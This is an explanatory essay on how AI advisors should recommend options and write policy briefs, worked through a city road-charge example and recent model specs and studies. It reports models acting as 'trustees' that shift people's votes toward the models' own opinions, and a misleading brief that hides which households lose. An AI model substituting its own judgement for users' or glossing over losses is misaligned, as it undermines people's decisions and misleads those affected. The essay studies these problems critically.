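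Next, the advisor should show the objectors the passage about them and ask whether they recognise themselves. If they don't, it should correct the passage or print their complaint beside it. Fish and colleagues suggest a similar test for larger consultations, in which participants vote on one another's original statements alongside the AI's. The city would adopt the AI's list only if no resident's statement revealed a group the list had ignored. This test can catch a model's mistakes without anyone having to understand how the model works, but it can't help people who never took part.

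Finally, the report should separate disputes of fact from disputes of value. Suppose two bus riders reject an exemption for night-shift drivers. One mistakenly thinks these drivers could take a bus. The other knows there is no bus and still thinks that everyone who uses the road should pay. Seeing a timetable might change the first rider's mind, but probably not the second's. An advisor can often tell the two kinds of dispute apart by asking, "If the forecast turned out to be wrong, would you still hold this view?" The city can then send the factual questions to its analysts and the questions of value to the council.

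## Decide whether the AI should recommend an option

After the analysis and the consultation, the mayor may ask the AI advisor which option to choose. The advisor could lay out the options without picking one. It could give a conditional recommendation of the form "if you give this value priority, choose this option". Or it could say which option it favors and why.

### Lay out the options

In *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2007) compared the roles scientists can play in policy to ways of answering a visitor who asks where to eat. An "issue advocate" names one restaurant. An "honest broker" provides a guide to all the restaurants in town and lets the visitor choose. Pielke thought democracies need both. He worried more about advocates who present their preference as if the science required it.

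An AI in the honest broker's role would give the mayor a table of the four road-charge options with their gains and losses, without recommending one. There is a good case for leaving the choice to the mayor, who, unlike the AI, answers to voters. People who disagree can also use the same table more easily if it doesn't recommend an option that some of them oppose.

The usual objection is that somebody has to decide what goes in the guide. The road-charge table lists three charges, but the city could mix them in any proportion. Suppose the mayor wants to help bus riders as much as possible without costing any group more than $100 a year on average. Of the listed charges, only Exemptions qualifies, and it gives each bus rider $50. If effects scale in proportion, a mix of 60% Buses and 40% Exemptions also qualifies and gives each bus rider $200, but a mayor who saw only the list would miss it.

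Choosing which effects and groups to show is a judgement too. Pielke's partial answer was that a group of experts with different views is usually a better honest broker than one person. A city could copy this by letting each party on the council add options and effects to the table before the AI fills it in. The council would still have to judge what to include, but more people would have a say.

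A longer table also takes longer to understand. A mayor with ten minutes to spare may just pick the option at the top.

### Tie each option to a value

The advisor can do more of this work for the mayor by making a conditional recommendation. For example, it could say that Buses leads if a dollar to a driver with no alternative counts as much as one to two dollars to anyone else, and that Exemptions leads if it counts as much as two and a half. The mayor decides how much that dollar should count, and the advisor works out which option leads as a result. Dividing the work this way is sensible because the AI is better at the arithmetic.

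This works only if the value is specific enough to favour one option. "If fairness matters most" could support Rebate, which shares the revenue equally, Exemptions, which has the smallest worst loss of the three charges, or No charge, which takes nothing from anyone. An advisor that links fairness to only one of these is recommending that option while appearing not to.

The advisor also chooses which values to mention. Saying "If you care about vulnerable people, choose Exemptions" makes every other choice sound callous, although some vulnerable people ride the bus and would gain six times as much from Buses. Many people also haven't settled on a weight. A mayor who has never thought about whether it should be 1.5 or 2.5 may ask what the advisor thinks, and the advisor must then still decide whether to recommend an option.

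### State a view and give reasons

Sometimes declining to recommend is unhelpful. Pielke imagined a group of people who see a tornado coming. They all want to survive, so they need someone to tell them where the shelter is, and a balanced survey of the alternatives would waste time. Few policy choices are this easy, but some come close. Buses leads at every weight between one and two, so if everyone on the council accepts a weight in that range, an advisor that answered "it depends on your values" would overstate how much their disagreement matters.

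Stating a view also lets people challenge it. If an advisor leans towards Buses without saying so, that preference may affect the order of the options or the length of each description, and the mayor is unlikely to notice. If the advisor says "I would choose Buses, because I count every household's dollar equally", the mayor can reject the premise.

The case against recommending an option is that the advisor has no right to settle the question of value and may have too much influence over the answer. Nobody elected it, it loses nothing if the policy fails, and the mayor may find it very persuasive.

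### What developers and researchers propose

Suppose a councillor represents a district where almost everyone rides the bus, and asks an AI which charge to support. The bus option would give each of these households $300 a year. The drivers who would lose $550 live in other districts and can't vote against the councillor, so the user would gain at the expense of people outside the conversation.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft text for such cases that an AI company could add to a model's instructions. The proposal is tentative and took a couple of days to write. Under this proposal, the AI should advise the user and leave the decision to them, but it should recommend an option if the user asks for a recommendation and has provided enough context. If the user is overlooking a serious harm to others, the AI can raise it openly,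 for example with "One thing that I'll flag separately", but should not present the concern as an answer to the user's question. If the user goes ahead anyway, the AI should normally help.

The draft came out of four imagined scenarios, which Forethought also put to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini:

- The head of an AI company asks whether to pause development, because the safety team cannot rule out that its latest model is deceptive. Forethought wanted the AI to question the choice between pausing and continuing, point out likely biases and suggest involving more people. The current AIs did "fairly bad", mostly giving detailed strategic analysis.
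- An aide asks which health bills a senator in a competitive seat should prioritise. The ideal answer picks bills that could pass and would be popular at home, then separately mentions a pandemic preparedness bill that is neither but could matter enormously. A couple of the AIs mentioned that bill's importance, but only in passing.
- An OpenAI executive has to divide computing power between teams, just before a meeting where they will all lobby for more. The AIs were too opinionated and did not question whether a meeting was the right way to decide.
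- A product manager at a bank wants a career change. The AIs did reasonably well, but Forethought wanted more questions about the person's reasons.

The senator's aide example is the most similar to the councillor's case, because in both the user's political interest differs from the public's. An AI that followed the draft would tell the councillor that the Buses option is best for the district, and then mention the drivers who lose $550.

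However, under the draft, the AI should also leave out points that the user might find preachy or irrelevant. This makes sense in a chat about careers, but in policy advice it makes the councillors who care least about the drivers the least likely to hear about the drivers' losses. A human official would not leave a loss out of a briefing because the minister found it tiresome. The losses are part of an answer about policy, so an advisor should report them even if the user might not want to hear about them.

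OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, is its public description of how its models should behave. It is in force, although OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. By default, a model should approach questions objectively. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses that they would like to hear it. A model that followed the Spec would therefore give the councillor an even-handed answer unless they asked for the case for Buses.

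The revised Spec also covers people outside the conversation. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news outlet's comparison of the new text with the August version, reports that the model needs explicit and specific permission before it causes side effects that harm others beyond what social norms allow. This rule would protect the drivers very little, because it covers side effects of the model's own work, whereas here the council would impose the loss, and a road charge is well within social norms. The revision also moved the rule from the Spec's highest rank to one where users can override it, so a user could give permission on behalf of the people harmed.

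A new section on acting with care is more relevant. It states that the model's work also affects people who appear in a task or rely on the results, and that the model should follow the setting's professional norms. In a city's policy office, those norms could well include reporting who loses from a policy. But the Spec's instruction to mention important trade-offs between reasonable approaches applies when there is reason to think the user would want to compare them, which again depends on the councillor's interest.

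OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written before the October revision, gives a principled reason for this restraint. It explains that models should not independently pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity, because the company would then be deciding moral questions for everybody. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. The people who might fall ill are not in the conversation, and the model leaves their protection to the law and the user's conscience.

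Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's character and judgement than OpenAI's approach does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the October revision has, if anything, widened this difference. Under the constitution, Claude should weigh harm to third parties and society when it decides how to help, and should not harm or deceive third parties on a user's behalf. It should also point out when a plan seems mistaken, while respecting the user's right to decide. On contested political questions, it should by default give balanced information and keep its own opinions to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do.

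Claude would therefore have good reason to tell the councillor about the drivers, and to refuse to write a leaflet telling drivers that nobody loses. It is less clear whether Claude would recommend Buses. The councillor's question about which charge suits the district is mostly factual, but answering it also takes a side in a political dispute.

The Green Book requires British officials to report every group that loses, but none of these texts clearly requires the same of an advisor. This is understandable, because they also have to cover recipes and computer code. A city that wants such a rule should write it into its own instructions to the AI, so that reporting doesn't depend on the model's prediction of what a particular councillor wants.

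### Follow people's wishes or judge their interests

An advisor that recommends an option must also decide how to treat the user's judgement. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who do what their constituents want, from trustees, who use their own judgement about what is good for their constituents. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". The voters could disagree, and in 1780 he gave up the seat because he expected to lose it.

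In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in these roles. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, including 39 Democrats and 36 Republicans. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller model from each company) then voted on 15 policies on behalf of each person. Ten of the policies were contested, such as a higher minimum wage and more immigration. The researchers judged that experts largely agree on the other five, which included vaccination and free trade.

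As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a "yes" or "no" result would be for that person in the short and long term, and the researchers combined the scores with a weight. One case shows how much the weight matters. Maria, a Republican who cares for elderly parents, would probably vote against universal healthcare, so the delegate voted no. The trustee gave these scores:

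| Result | Short-term benefit to Maria | Long-term benefit to Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Universal healthcare passes | 55 | 70 |
| It fails | 75 | 50 |

If *a* is the weight on the short term, the trustee votes yes when

55*a* + 70(1 − *a*) > 75*a* + 50(1 − *a*),

which is true when *a* is below 0.5. Whoever sets the weight therefore decides Maria's vote.

The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy, without describing a voter. The next table shows how often votes on the contested policies matched that opinion. In the last column, the trustee gave most weight to the long term.

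| Votes compared | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republicans, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independents, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Incomes under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Incomes over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

When the models judged what was good for people, the answers they gave shifted towards the models' own opinions, and the shift was largest for Republicans and poorer people. Average support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. The answers also shifted towards expert opinion where experts agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and agreement with experts in the answers for Republicans rose from 68% to 87%.

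As a rough rule, an AI should act as a trustee on factual questions and as a delegate on questions of value, but most policies raise both kinds of question. Economists' broad agreement on free trade, for instance, does not settle what a country owes to workers who lose their jobs to imports.

The experiment has other weaknesses. No real voters took part, so nobody knows whether the delegates predicted votes correctly or the trustees served anyone's interests. Some trustees also seem to have supported whichever policy the prompt proposed. GPT-4o mini favoured raising tariffs on behalf of 97% of the voters, but when the researchers reversed the wording, it favoured keeping tariffs low on behalf of all of them. Fulay and colleagues suspect that this model was not capable enough for the task. The models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but each company's larger model showed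 a bigger difference between the two roles than its smaller one.

The trustees in this experiment also considered only the voter's own welfare. A trustee for a bus rider would vote for Buses however much drivers lost. If a driver supported Exemptions to help other people's children, a trustee would vote against it because the driver would lose $25, even though the driver was willing to accept that loss. After choosing whether an AI should follow the voter's judgement as a delegate or its own as a trustee, its designers would still have to decide whose losses it should count.

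Under OpenAI's revised Spec, the model should point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, without treating its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have made. For Maria, that would mean mentioning her parents' medical costs and then letting her vote. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model that follows instructions only literally fails its users where they most need help, but one that privately decides what they "really" want "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The Spec's approach is a reasonable compromise, though Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases.

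### Match the role to the person asking

A citizen who asks, "Which charge would leave me better off?" should get a direct answer. For a typical bus rider the answer is Buses, and the advisor can add a sentence on who would pay for it. If the citizen asks, "How should I vote?", a conditional recommendation is safer, because voters are entitled to weigh their neighbours' losses as they see fit. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes", and the October revision kept that promise. But it wouldn't prevent an honest recommendation from swaying a million people who had each asked for it.

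A minister is better placed to handle a recommendation. British officials routinely recommend an option to ministers, who can question them, ask other departments and reject the advice. The minister also has a manifesto, which supplies some of the values, and has to defend the decision in Parliament. An AI could fill the same role as the officials if it names the value judgement behind its recommendation and the minister has time to challenge it. If the minister is going to approve the recommendation without examining it, the AI is effectively making the decision, and conditional advice is better because it requires the minister to choose.

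The advisor should also ask whether the minister wants to know which option is best for the country or which will help them keep their seat. A minister may ask the first question while hoping for an answer to the second. An AI can answer both, but it should keep the answers separate.

A legislature has no single set of values for an advisor to serve, since its members were elected to represent different views. If one official AI told the whole council that Buses was best, it would be siding with some members against others. The US Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost and publishes lists of policy options, but it makes no policy recommendations, which helps both parties to use its figures. An AI that serves a whole legislature should follow that example, while each party can still ask its own advisor for a view.

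### When very many people ask the same few models

Having separate advisors achieves less if every party asks the same model. Condorcet showed in 1785 why independent judgement is valuable. Suppose each of a council's 101 members has a 60% chance of being right about a factual question, such as whether Buses would shorten journeys. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of an AI that is right 90% of the time, each member is much more likely to be right, but the majority will be right only 90% of the time.

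Real councillors read the same newspapers and follow their parties, so they are less independent than this and the loss would be smaller. A good enough AI would also beat the 98%. But the example shows that advice can improve each person's judgement and still make the group's decision worse.

Questions of value have no such score. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, an opinion piece, argues that people who all consult one model "inherit this same commitment without ever making it". It asks whether a model designed to promote long-term well-being should persuade everyone to become vegetarian. The trustee experiment gives this worry some support. The models' average support for people eating less meat to protect the environment was 65% when they voted as delegates and about 96% when they voted as trustees. The opinion piece also points out that two people who disagree can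 each move towards the other's view, but a user can hardly change the model's view, so it is mostly the user's view that changes.

Asking a second model provides only a limited check on the first. In the trustee experiment, the four models came from two rival companies, but their answers agreed on seven of the ten contested policies as first worded. A council can better protect its independence by having members write down their own ranking of the options, with reasons, before anyone consults an AI. If most members later change their minds in the same direction, they can identify the argument that persuaded them and ask someone who disagrees to respond to it.

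## Write the advice

A busy mayor may read only a page or two, so most of the earlier analysis affects the decision only through a short brief. Fourie and colleagues think drafting may be what language models currently do best in policymaking, but a model can write a smooth, misleading brief as quickly as a good one.

### The parts of a brief

The brief should open with the decision and the baseline, because every gain and loss depends on them. The question "Should the city charge for driving into the centre, compared with adopting no charge?" allows for all four options, unlike a question about how to spend the revenue.

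A table of effects by group comes next. The UK government's Green Book recommends a summary table with a row for each option, starting with business as usual. The columns cover overall value, effects that can't be valued in money, the public finances, and the effects on different groups and places, each with its main uncertainties.

A missing figure leaves an empty cell in a table, so it is easier to notice there than in a vague paragraph, whoever wrote the brief. *Sci2Pol* (2025) compares policy briefs by experts and language models on the same scientific papers. In one example, about removing carbon dioxide from the air, the expert brief gave the extra amounts in tonnes for 2030 and 2050, while GPT-4o wrote only a broad summary. The example was chosen to illustrate a fault, and GPT-4o is an old model, so it doesn't show how often current models leave out figures.

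After the table, the brief should name the people who lose under each option and state whether anyone has committed to compensating them. Many readers will look only at the table's totals and not work out who loses, and the table can't show whether compensation has been promised or is only possible.

The brief should then separate disputes of fact from disputes of value, as the consultation report does. The New Zealand government's *Regulatory Impact Statement template* asks officials to list the gaps in their evidence, explain what they did about them, and consider whether Cabinet can still make an informed decision. Someone signs a statement that the analysis is a reasonable view of the likely effects. When an AI drafts the brief, a named official should still sign it so the mayor has someone to question.

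The advisor then makes conditional recommendations, so that the mayor knows which option each set of values supports. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI answers in general. If several standards of judgement are plausible, the model should give conditional answers, and if the user needs a decision, it should recommend an option and state its assumptions.

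Last, the brief should explain what would change the advice. British officials calculate "switching values", which show how far an assumption would have to move before an option stopped being good value, and the same method can show when one option overtakes another. If every dollar counts equally, Buses leads Rebate by $500 per 100 households, or $12.50 for each bus rider, so Rebate takes the lead if bus riders gain $287 a year instead of $300. If a dollar to drivers with no alternative counts double, Exemptions takes the lead once the bus riders' gain falls below $285. In both cases an error of about 5% in one forecast would change the recommendation, so the mayor should probably have someone check that forecast before debating the weights at length.

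### Two briefs on the same charge

The only figure in the following brief is correct. The phrases in bold do the damage.

> A road charge would speed up traffic and pay for better buses. **Residents benefit overall**, gaining **an average of $47.50 a year** per household. **We all want** a city that is easy to get around, and the consultation found wide support for a fair system. **Some costs would be incurred**, and concerns about affordability were noted. Spending the revenue on buses **strikes a balance that works for drivers and bus riders alike**. We recommend the Buses option.

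A mayor could approve this without learning that 60 of every 100 households lose.

| Phrase | What the mayor doesn't learn | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Residents benefit overall", "an average of $47.50" | Most households lose, and large gains to bus riders pull the average up | "Forty of every 100 households gain $300 a year and 60 lose." |
| "We all want" | People who share the goal disagree about who should pay for it | "Bus riders gain from this option, and both groups of drivers pay for it." |
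| "Some costs would be incurred" | Who pays, and how much | "Drivers with no alternative lose $150 a year on average, and five households lose $550." |
| "Strikes a balance that works for drivers and bus riders alike" | The drivers have not agreed to anything | "This option favours bus riders. Drivers have not agreed to it." |

The passive voice lets a writer mention a loss without knowing who would bear it, as in "costs would be incurred." A simple editing rule is that a brief should state who would bear each loss and how large it would be.

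A proposed compromise needs to include a specific trade-off rule. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to propose a compromise between two answers to a moral dilemma. The prompt bars vague "balancing both" language and requires a trade-off rule of at most 15 words, such as a threshold or a priority. The city could ask for the same thing. People can accept or reject "Exempt a driver if no bus runs near their home at shift time", but "a balanced approach to exemptions" doesn't tell them who would be exempt.

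Here is a brief on the same decision that doesn't create a false consensus.

> You are deciding whether the city should charge for driving into its centre and, if so, which version of the charge to adopt. The table shows our forecast of the average yearly effect on a household, counting both money and time, compared with no charge.

| Option | Bus riders (40 of every 100 households) | Flexible drivers (35) | Drivers with no alternative (25) | Worst-hit households |
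|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | $0 | $0 | $0 | None |
| Buses | +$300 | −$100 | −$150 | Five lose $550 |
| Rebate | +$100 | +$150 | −$200 | Not estimated |
| Exemptions | +$50 | −$10 | −$25 | Not estimated |

> Drivers with no alternative lose under every charge we examined, and flexible drivers also lose under Buses and Exemptions. The city has not committed to compensating anyone. We forecast that bus riders would gain $300 under Buses, but the bus drivers' union disputes this because it doubts that the new routes can run on time. A three-month trial would help to settle that dispute. Residents also disagree about whether people who have to drive should pay at all, which more data will not resolve. If a dollar counts the same for every household, Buses is the best option, though Rebate would overtake it if bus riders gained $287 instead of $300. If a dollar to drivers with no alternative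 counts two and a half times as much, Exemptions is best, although No charge comes close. If it counts three times as much, keeping No charge is best. If you mainly want as many households as possible to gain, Rebate is best. We don't yet know how the worst-hit drivers would fare under Rebate or Exemptions, and we have not estimated effects on people who live outside the city.

This brief is several times as long as the first, and some mayors will read only the opening line. The advisor could therefore open with this sentence: "Buses has the largest total gain, but 60 of every 100 households lose from it, including five that lose $550 a year." It is only ten words longer than the sentence about residents benefiting overall.

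### What readers' approval can show

Before sending a brief, the advisor could ask people on each side whether they approve of it. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested AI answers this way on 20 contested US issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. They adapted questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heavily slanted, and put them to five AI models. They also had GPT 5.4 write one answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. For the resulting dataset, PARETO, 7,434 Americans each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

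The study's standard for a neutral answer is "maximum equal approval". An answer is on the frontier if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. The next table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of issues on which each answer was the neutral one.

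| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Neutral answer on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| Conservative (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Liberal (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
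| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

It isn't enough for the two sides to like an answer about equally. On average, they liked Grok's default answers almost equally, but both sides liked the balanced answer more. Grok's default was on the frontier for 5% of issues, compared with 85% for the balanced answer.

On average, each side rated the balanced answer surprisingly close to an answer written to support its own view, less than 10% lower. The gap was larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all.

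The default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from liberals than from conservatives, with the widest gap for GPT. Grok had no clear lean overall because its liberal leans on issues such as abortion and its conservative leans on issues such as deportation cancelled out. On school vouchers, most of the models' default answers won more approval from conservatives. Newer models released since then may lean differently.

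These results are encouraging for anyone who writes for a divided council. But the study's frontier measures how much people approve of an answer, unlike the Pareto frontier for the road charge, which measures how the options affect them. Drivers could rate a brief on Buses as highly as bus riders do and still lose $150 a year if the mayor acts on it.

Both sides can also approve of a misleading text. Suppose a polite, even-handed brief falsely claims that no household would lose more than $150 under Buses, and most readers can't tell that this is false. If 55 of the 60 driver households score the brief 0.7 and the five who lose $550 score it 0, the drivers' average is still 0.64. Every issue in the study had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, so this brief would look like a typical success.

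Stray and colleagues accept that "approval is not synonymous with truth". They expect each side to object to the other's misleading arguments, which would make answers more accurate, but they leave this for future research to test. Relying on such objections seems most likely to work when each side knows the facts and is watching for tricks, as on abortion or guns. It is less likely to protect five households that nobody has heard of. The city should therefore check the figures first and use approval to test the tone.

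### What naming the losers does to trust and support

A mayor may worry that the policy will fail if a frank brief becomes public. Experiments suggest that openness about drawbacks reduces support for some policies but usually doesn't reduce trust.

*Facing trade-offs* (Rettig, Gärtner and Schoen, 2023) surveyed 2,233 people in Germany about climate policies. Half of them read versions that named a group the policy would harm. One version proposed renovating all buildings to save energy, "even if this would significantly increase rents". Support was 4 to 28 percentage points lower among people who read about the harm, and their answers were less certain.

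Support fell least for a ban on new cars with combustion engines, the most widely discussed of the five policies. Rettig and colleagues suggest that people may already have known about its drawbacks. If so, a city that doesn't mention a policy's losses keeps the support it gains only until somebody else mentions them. The experiment was also a harsh test, because each added clause named a harm without giving its size or offering a remedy. A brief can include the size of the harm and a remedy, and the researchers think policymakers may do best with proposals that address the harm to disadvantaged groups.

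In *How do Europeans want to fight climate change?*, Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2025) studied attitudes to 16 policies in four countries. They gave people different versions of the same policy and found that those who distrusted politicians were the most sensitive to the costs a version implied. These people are also the least likely to believe a brief that mentions no costs.

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports two UK trials that measured trust directly. In the first, people who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine read either a persuasive text adapted from the health service's website or a balanced one. The balanced text covered trial results, side-effect rates and what scientists did not yet know. The two groups trusted their texts about equally (5.28 and 5.39 out of 7) and were equally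 willing to get vaccinated.

The second trial is closer to the road charge because it concerned a collective decision about whether to build a nuclear power station. The 1,034 participants trusted the balanced text slightly more than the persuasive one, which was based on government documents (4.92 versus 4.70). But those who read the persuasive text supported the power station more. Nobody measured support beforehand, so the persuasive text may have raised it, the balanced text may have lowered it, or both.

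In both trials, the balanced text did best with people who were already sceptical or neutral. The most enthusiastic supporters of vaccines, about 14% of the first sample, trusted the persuasive text slightly more. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) also links the effect of admitting uncertainty to readers' prior beliefs. A brief open about losses may therefore reassure the charge's critics but disappoint its keenest supporters.

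Larger experiments on vaccine communication found a similar tension. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes studies of more than 13,000 Danes and Americans in which openness about a vaccine's drawbacks reduced acceptance but increased trust. The researchers argue that trust matters more in the long run, because a government will need it for the next crisis.

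This is a real disadvantage for a mayor who wants the charge to pass. But the brief is meant to help the mayor decide, and support that depends on people not knowing about a $550 loss is a poor guide to what the city wants. The mayor can still campaign for the charge afterwards. Kerr and colleagues point out that a text could be open about drawbacks and also recommend an option, as a good brief often does, but they did not test a text of this kind.

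### Avoid false balance

An advisor that tries hard to report every side can create false balance, which means presenting a well-established finding and its rejection by a small fringe as equally credible. Suppose a few residents insist that road charges never speed up traffic. A brief saying "Opinions differ on whether charges reduce congestion" would be wrong, because traffic in New York's zone sped up after its charge began. One of the rules Kerr and colleagues tested is "balance, not false balance", which means describing the benefits and costs of each option while making clear what most of the evidence supports.

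*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that three openly available models did not slip into false balance when users sounded doubtful about climate change, vaccines or evolution. But scientists' agreement on those subjects is well known and probably appears thousands of times in a model's training data. No such consensus exists about next year's traffic in one city, so this result doesn't show that a model would stand by a sound local forecast when a mayor doubts it.

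It can also be unwise to leave out a mistaken belief that many residents hold. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* notes that, in earlier research, messages that gave the opposing view and then refuted it were more credible and persuasive than one-sided messages. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* reports that, in one study, this format worked especially well for people who believed the misinformation more strongly, though results vary with context. The brief could therefore read, "Some residents expect no effect on traffic. In New York, speeds in the charging zone rose by 11%, and we forecast a smaller rise here because our charge is lower."

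Balance on questions of value can be false too. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* points out that a model that calls two options "equally good" may be adding an unsupported claim. Buses and Exemptions are equally good only at one weight, about 2.19. If the advisor means that the choice depends on the mayor's values, it should write that instead.

Facts and values can be hard to separate. Stray and colleagues suspect that most apparent disputes of fact are about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. A driver may reject the city's forecast because the last one was wrong. In that case, the brief should give the forecast, the driver's reason for doubting it, and the record of past forecasts, which both the driver and the city can check.

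### Stop the list of losers from blocking every change

People who oppose any charge could quote the second brief selectively. They could print "Families to lose $550 a year" on a leaflet and leave out the 40 households that gain $300. The German experiment suggests this would work, since a single clause about a harm reduced support. Almost every policy has losers, so requiring every brief to name them could make it harder to change anything.

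One remedy is to describe No charge as fully as the other options. A row of zeros leaves out the traffic jams that would continue and the 40 of every 100 households that would go without the $300 a year Buses would give them. These households don't count as losers, but the mayor should still see their number beside the losses. Including it also makes it easier to correct anyone who quotes the brief selectively.

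The council can also decide in advance which losses require a response. Suppose it sets the limit at $300 a year. The brief would still report the $100 that flexible drivers lose under Buses, but that loss alone would not delay the decision. For the five households above the limit, the council would have to offer compensation, change the design or explain publicly why it will do neither, but no household could veto the decision. Full compensation would take $2,750 of the bus riders' $12,000 gain, if the city could identify the five households.

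A driver who pays the charge every working day will notice the loss even if the brief omits it. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* argues that emphasising only a vaccine's benefits can undermine confidence, especially when people's own observations seem to contradict the message. A driver who has read that "residents benefit overall" may lose confidence in the same way when the first bill arrives.

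None of this will stop every unfair campaign, and some good policies will fail because people remember one family's story better than a table of figures. If that happens too often, the city can change who can block a decision, for example by setting a date for a final council vote. That deals with the obstruction directly and still lets the mayor know who would be worse off.

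## Test the advisor for omitted losers and hidden priorities

An AI advisor can name every losing group in one brief and omit one from the next, so a city can't tell from a single brief how often this happens. The omissions may also follow a pattern, because training gives a language model priorities that nobody in the city chose.

### How training merges people's preferences

A language model first learns from a huge amount of text. Many companies then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a single score, and the company trains the language model to write answers that score highly. This works well when people mostly agree, but when they want different things, one score has to represent all their preferences.

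*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that under idealised assumptions the reward model ranks answers by the Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter prefers it to another option. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) adds that designers can end up with this rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

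Suppose the 100 households in the road-charge city rated three answers, each recommending one of the charges. Rebate would again win, with 110 points to 105 for Buses and 85 for Exemptions. The reward model would therefore score the Rebate answer highest, although 65 households prefer Buses to Rebate.

The usual reward model assumes that the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>).

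The scores that best fit these households are about 0.13 for Rebate, 0.07 for Buses and −0.20 for Exemptions. The next table compares the shares these scores predict with the actual shares.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer Buses to Rebate | 65% | 48% |
| Prefer Rebate to Exemptions | 75% | 58% |
| Prefer Exemptions to Buses | 60% | 43% |

The majority preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce, so the fitted scores reverse two of them. Under Arrow's theorem, the Borda count has no perfect replacement, but a developer who uses it has still chosen it over other rules.

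The result assumes that the developer knows what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Real reward models are trained on far fewer comparisons and have to generalise from them. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that such a model can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. Some developers also keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers, which leads to ranking options by how many head-to-head contests they win. For the road charge, this produces a three-way tie because each charge wins one contest.

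The Borda count also depends on which answers people compare. If the list contained two wordings of Rebate and households split evenly between them, Buses would win with 170 points to 160 for each wording. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could easily happen in training.

A comparison doesn't record how much the rater cares, which is a more basic problem for people with a lot to lose. A driver who would lose $550 under Buses and one who would lose $50 both just pick an answer other than Buses. With one comparison per person, a developer can't tell an indifferent population from one split between two strongly opposed halves. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough under some conditions.

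They also discuss Nash learning from human feedback, a method that doesn't use a single score. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in a vote. For the three charges, that means recommending Buses 50% of the time, Exemptions 30% and Rebate 20%. This preserves the disagreement better than always recommending Rebate, but a mayor who asked only once would see one confident answer and no sign of the other two.

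### People the merged score serves badly

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimated how such training affects each person whose preferences go into it. They used the choices of 2,387 people who had compared pairs of AI answers. They estimated how much 15 features of an answer mattered to each person, then calculated how well a model trained on everyone's choices would serve that person compared with picking one of the two answers at random.

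Some people did worse than they would have with random picks. This also happened when the researchers chose the model that maximised total welfare, so part of the cause is that one model has to serve people who want incompatible things.

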